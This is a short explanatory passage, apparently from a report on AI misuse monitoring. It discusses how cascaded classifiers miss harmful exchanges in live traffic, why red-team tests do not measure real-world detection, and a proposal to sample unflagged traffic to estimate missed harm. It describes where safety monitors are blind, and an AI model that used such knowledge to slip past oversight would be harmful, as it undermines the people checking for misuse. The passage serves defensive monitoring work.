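### Missed harm in live traffic

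Refusal rates don't measure how many harmful exchanges a monitor missed, so a drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is an improvement only if the monitor still detects at least as large a share of them.

Both companies measure detection using attacks by experts or by other models. These tests are valuable because the testers know which requests are harmful, and because skilled attackers are a service's most dangerous users. But the tests don't measure what share of real misuse a monitor catches. Real users may be less skilled than the testers, which would make them easier to catch, or they may ask about things nobody thought to test.

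In a cascade, the largest blind spot is the traffic that the probe doesn't flag for the second classifier. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, this was 94.5% of the total. An operator could check it by sending a random 1% of the unflagged traffic to the second classifier. On a service with a million exchanges a day, this would add 9,450 to the 55,000 that the classifier already processes, or about 17% more work. If one in 100,000 unflagged exchanges were harmful, the sample would contain one about every 11 days, which the classifier would have to recognize and a person would have to confirm.

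Such a check would still miss harm that neither the probe nor the classifier can recognize, but it would give a rough minimum for the number of harmful exchanges the probe lets through. The operator could track that number across model releases.
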